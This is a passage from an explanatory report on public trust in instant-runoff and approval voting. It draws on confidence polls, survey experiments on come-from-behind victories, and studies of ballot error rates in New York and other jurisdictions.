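Fewer pollsters have asked whether people trust an IRV count. *Exhibit A Part 2 2013 Post Election Survey Summary Results*, which comes from the City of Minneapolis rather than a campaign, reports that 30 percent of respondents were very confident that IRV had counted votes accurately, 47 percent were confident, 15 percent were not entirely confident and 4 percent were not at all confident.

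Only 53 percent of the same respondents wanted to use IRV in future city elections. This means at least 24 percent trusted the count without saying they wanted to keep IRV, so people who vote against it may still trust its results.

In Minneapolis, 86 percent of respondents said that a delay in announcing winners would not change their opinion of IRV. But in the 2026 Washington poll, 79 percent said it was important to know the winners within a day or two.

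Even answers to a direct question about confidence may reflect politics more than the voting method. According to MIT Election Lab's *Voter confidence*, the strongest influence on a voter's confidence is whether that voter's candidate won. In October 2024, Bangor Daily News (2024) reported that 60 percent of Mainers were confident in the coming presidential count, with confidence at 88 percent among Democrats, 44 percent among Republicans and 45 percent among independents. Maine uses IRV for president, but Donald Trump had spent four years falsely claiming that the 2020 election was stolen, and that claim reached voters in every state. The gap between the parties is weak evidence about IRV without a comparison to similar states that don't use it.

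### When the first-round leader loses

An experiment can separate the effect of the voting method from the effect of the result by showing people similar elections under different rules. Cerrone and McClintock (2023) did this in *Come‐from‐behind victories under ranked‐choice voting and runoff*, using a result modeled on Poliquin's defeat. They call such a result a come-from-behind victory, meaning that the leader on first choices loses after the later rounds.

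The Electoral Reform Research Group's *Insights from Maine and Other States Brief* describes an experiment run between October 19 and November 8, 2020. The 3,471 participants were registered voters who took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They judged a result under plurality, IRV or a separate runoff, with or without a come-from-behind victory. In the plurality version, the winner lacked a majority and would probably have lost a second round. A satisfaction score combined seven ratings, including fairness, transparency and legitimacy.

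Participants were fairly satisfied with plurality and runoffs but significantly less satisfied with IRV. They were also much less satisfied when the initial leader lost to the second-place candidate under IRV than when the same thing happened in a runoff. They were not troubled when plurality elected someone without a majority, which is the problem IRV is meant to solve.

Dissatisfaction with the IRV results also varied by party, at 51 percent among Republicans, 42 percent among independents and 37 percent among Democrats. But party cannot explain the overall difference between the methods, because Republicans and Democrats saw all three methods. The experiment therefore provides better evidence than any of the polls do that the method itself can affect how people judge a result.

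The study has two weaknesses. Its participants were Mechanical Turk workers, who are not representative of American voters, though the researchers adjusted for age, education and politics. They also judged an imaginary election under a rule that most of them did not know. People unfamiliar with a method were less satisfied with it, especially if it was IRV, while people very familiar with a method were about equally satisfied whichever one it was. The brief concludes that voters "learn to like" IRV. That may be true, but people who already liked IRV may have been more inclined to learn about it.

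Another survey experiment, *Ranked-Choice Voting and Democratic Attitudes*, tested whether IRV makes people think better of democracy and of the candidates even when their favorite loses. It found some support for the idea that taking part in an IRV election affects how people see democracy. The two results are compatible, since someone can enjoy ranking candidates and still object when the leader loses.

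Participants in the experiment disliked come-from-behind victories, but many theorists would defend them. Such a victory does not violate any of the main criteria on which IRV and approval voting differ. If the first-round leader reaches the final round and loses, more voters preferred the winner. One thing IRV did right in Burlington was to defeat Wright, who was the Condorcet loser.

Such results are also much more common than the failures theorists study. Lockwood, who writes for the advocacy group Rank the Vote, says they occur in about 4 percent of American IRV elections. That is ten times the rate at which IRV fails to elect a Condorcet winner in Todd and Volić's collection.

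Cerrone and McClintock add that attempts to repeal IRV have usually followed early come-from-behind victories. Burlington and Pierce County fit this pattern. In Pierce County, Bunney led McCarthy by more than 26,000 votes with three candidates left and then lost. Alaska is an exception, because Peltola led from the first round in August 2022 and opponents of IRV still forced two repeal votes. San Francisco kept IRV after Melgar overtook Engardio in 2020. An early upset may make repeal more likely, but there are too few cases to estimate by how much.

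How officials release results may add to the suspicion. The Associated Press warned in *How ranked choice voting in New York's Democratic mayoral primary works* (Caruso) that people might question the outcome if a candidate with a comfortable lead on election night later lost.

### Mismarked and rejected ballots

A ranked ballot gives voters more ways to make a mistake. Stephen Pettigrew and Dylan Radley examined 3.09 million ballots from 165 races in Alaska, Maine, San Francisco and New York, as Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Study* reports. Parry and Kidd, in *Deficiencies in Recent Research on Ranked Choice Voting Ballot Error Rates*, give the breakdown:

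| Mistake | Share of all ballots | Share of those ballots rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate at several ranks | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| A skipped rank | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Several candidates at one rank | 0.6% | 65.8% |
| Any of these | 4.8% | 9.8% |

Most of these mistakes are harmless. If a voter ranks the same candidate first and second, officials can still count the first choice. But if a voter ranks two candidates first, officials can't tell which one the voter prefers. Overall, officials rejected about 0.47 percent of ballots.

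Pettigrew and Radley found that votes in ranked races were almost ten times as likely to be rejected as votes in other races. This implies a rejection rate of only about 0.05 percent in the other races, which is unusually low. In New York's 2025 primaries, Hutchinson and Mohamud counted ranked ballots with more than one first choice and single-choice ballots with more than one mark. The rates were 0.3 to 0.4 percent in both kinds of contest when the number of candidates was similar. The tenfold ratio therefore seems to depend heavily on which races are compared.

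A low overall rate can still hide differences between groups. Cormack (2023), in *More Choices, More Problems?*, compared New York's 65 state assembly districts in three mayoral elections:

| Election | Method | Average share of ballots voided | Correlation with share of college graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 general election | One choice | 1.4% | Not significant |
| 2017 Democratic primary | One choice | 1.8% | 0.18 |
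| 2021 Democratic primary | IRV | 1.2% | −0.73 |

IRV did not raise the overall rate of voided ballots, but these ballots became concentrated in districts with fewer graduates. Cormack estimated that 1.5 percent of ballots would be voided in a district with relatively few graduates, compared with 0.9 percent in one with relatively many. Districts with lower incomes also had more of their ballots voided. Race had no separate effect after Cormack accounted for education and income.

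Parry and Kidd object that Cormack should not have looked for differences between groups after finding no overall increase, but an unchanged average can hide a shift from one group of districts to another. Their stronger objection is that the 2021 race, with more than a dozen candidates, differed from the two lopsided elections before it. New York also recorded voided ballots differently before 2021. Because of these differences, IRV may not be responsible for the whole change.

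Experience seems to help. *More Chances, Fewer Problems?* (2026) repeated the analysis for the 2025 mayoral primary and found far fewer voided ballots. The link with education was weaker but remained.

District figures cannot show which individuals made the mistakes. Maloy and Ward (2021), in *The Impact of Input Rules and Ballot Options on Voting Error*, avoided this problem with an experiment. Shortly before the March 2020 presidential primaries, about 6,300 people in Colorado, Tennessee, Texas and Virginia filled in an online ballot for president. Each person was randomly assigned a ballot with six or eight candidates and asked to mark one name, rank the candidates or grade them from A to F.

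Ranking multiplied the odds of making at least one mistake by about 2.4, but it did not significantly change the odds of casting an uncountable ballot. The margin of error ranges from about 31 percent lower odds to 14 percent higher, so a large increase is unlikely. Black and Asian participants made more mistakes than the comparison group, but they did not cast significantly more uncountable ballots.

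Maloy and Ward's sample was younger than the electorate, and participants didn't fill in a long paper ballot with a dozen other contests on it. Still, their result and the ballot records both show that ranking causes more mistakes, but few of those mistakes keep a vote from being counted.

None of these researchers measured whether mistakes reduce trust. Many voters never learn that officials rejected their ballot, although scanners in New York warn people who vote in person. If rejected ballots do reduce trust, it is probably through news reports that some neighborhoods lose more votes than others.

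### What is known about approval voters

There is much less evidence on approval voting because so few places have used it. Ballotpedia's *Ranked choice voting* lists St. Louis as the only American locality using approval voting in September 2025.

Voters can mark as many names as they like on an approval ballot, so they cannot make the most damaging mistake on a ranked ballot, which is marking too many. Cormack suggests approval voting as an alternative for that reason. Maloy and Ward did not test approval ballots. The closest ballot they tested asked voters to grade candidates from A to F, which raised the odds of a mistake by about 39 percent compared with marking one name. It produced slightly fewer uncountable ballots, though that difference could be due to chance. Approval voting has only two grades, so it is probably easier than grading from A to F.

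Voters can misunderstand a ballot that is easy to mark. In the Show Me Victories poll, some St. Louis voters wrongly thought that approving a second candidate would help their favorite, and their ballots would not reveal this misunderstanding.

Researchers including Alós-Ferrer and Granić in Germany and Baujard, Igersheim, Laslier and others in France have also tried alternative ballots. Maloy and Ward note that this literature contains little about voting errors. Such trials are a good way to learn how people fill in approval ballots, but a trial that elects nobody, like the French one in 2002, cannot show whether the losing side would accept a real defeat.

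### Which failures could damage confidence

None of these researchers showed people a monotonicity failure or a case of favorite betrayal, or asked them to choose between a majority's favorite and a compromise that almost everyone accepts. The experiment on come-from-behind victories came closest to testing a criterion, but most theorists do not count such victories as failures.

How much each failure threatens voters' confidence is therefore a matter of judgment. A failure seems most likely to reduce confidence if the public can see it in the published results, it changes the winner, and the losing side can explain it in a sentence. The table applies these three tests, using the real elections as a guide.

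| Event | Visible in published results? | Changes the winner? | Easy to explain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRV: the first-choice leader loses | Yes | Yes, compared with plurality | Yes |
| IRV: ballots run out of choices | Yes | Seldom | Yes |
| IRV: the Condorcet winner loses | Only from the ballot file | Yes | Yes |
| IRV: a spoiler | Only from the ballot file | Yes | Yes |
| IRV: favorite betrayal or a no-show paradox | Only by recounting altered ballots | Only if voters had acted differently | Fairly |
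| IRV: a monotonicity failure | Only by recounting altered ballots | Only if voters had acted differently | No |
| IRV: a reinforcement failure | Only by regrouping the ballots | No | Fairly |
| Approval: the winner has less than half | Yes | No | Yes |
| Approval: a second approval defeats a favorite | No | Yes | Yes, but without proof |
| Approval: the Condorcet winner or a majority's favorite loses | No | Yes | Yes, but without proof |

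By these tests, the defeat of the candidate who led in first choices is the result most likely to damage confidence in IRV. It is also the only result in the table with experimental evidence behind it. Exhausted ballots are the next most likely to do so. They rarely decide an election, but officials publish how many there are, and opponents can describe them as votes thrown away.

The defeat of a Condorcet winner is a more serious failure than the defeat of the first-choice leader, but it is less likely to cause a revolt against the voting method. The complaint is easy to explain, since more Alaskans preferred Begich to Peltola than the reverse. But a candidate eliminated the way Begich was has the smallest group of committed supporters, while a defeated first-choice leader has the largest. In Burlington, supporters of Wright, who had led in first choices, drove much of the repeal effort.

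Monotonicity failures are the least likely to anger anyone. Most people told that Peltola could have lost by gaining 6,000 first-choice votes would assume the speaker had made a mistake. Neither side would have an obvious demand to make either, because Peltola's supporters were happy with the result and Begich's supporters had a better argument, which was that he won his head-to-head matchups.

Under approval voting, the candidate with the most votes in the published count always wins, which avoids the most visible problem. If people react to approval results as participants in the experiment reacted to plurality results, they should accept them fairly easily, even when less than half of voters approved of the winner. St. Louis is a partial exception because its approval primary is followed by a second election, which the primary's leader can lose. The experiment suggests that voters would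 mind this less than the same reversal under IRV.

The absence of proof could also reduce trust in approval voting. After a close race, the losing side can claim that its own supporters' second approvals caused its loss, and officials would be unable to disprove it. Erin Klein's side could have made this claim after losing Dartmouth's 2012 student election by seven votes. Under IRV, anyone with the ballot file could settle a dispute about second choices. Nobody has tested whether a suspicion that can't be checked damages trust more than a failure that can be proved.

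Approval voting faces a complaint similar to the one about first-choice leaders, but this version does not depend on any voting criterion. Dartmouth's alumni leaders said the method seemed inconsistent with "one person, one vote". The objection is mistaken, because every voter has the same right to mark each name, but it is easy to raise when the published totals add up to more than the number of voters.
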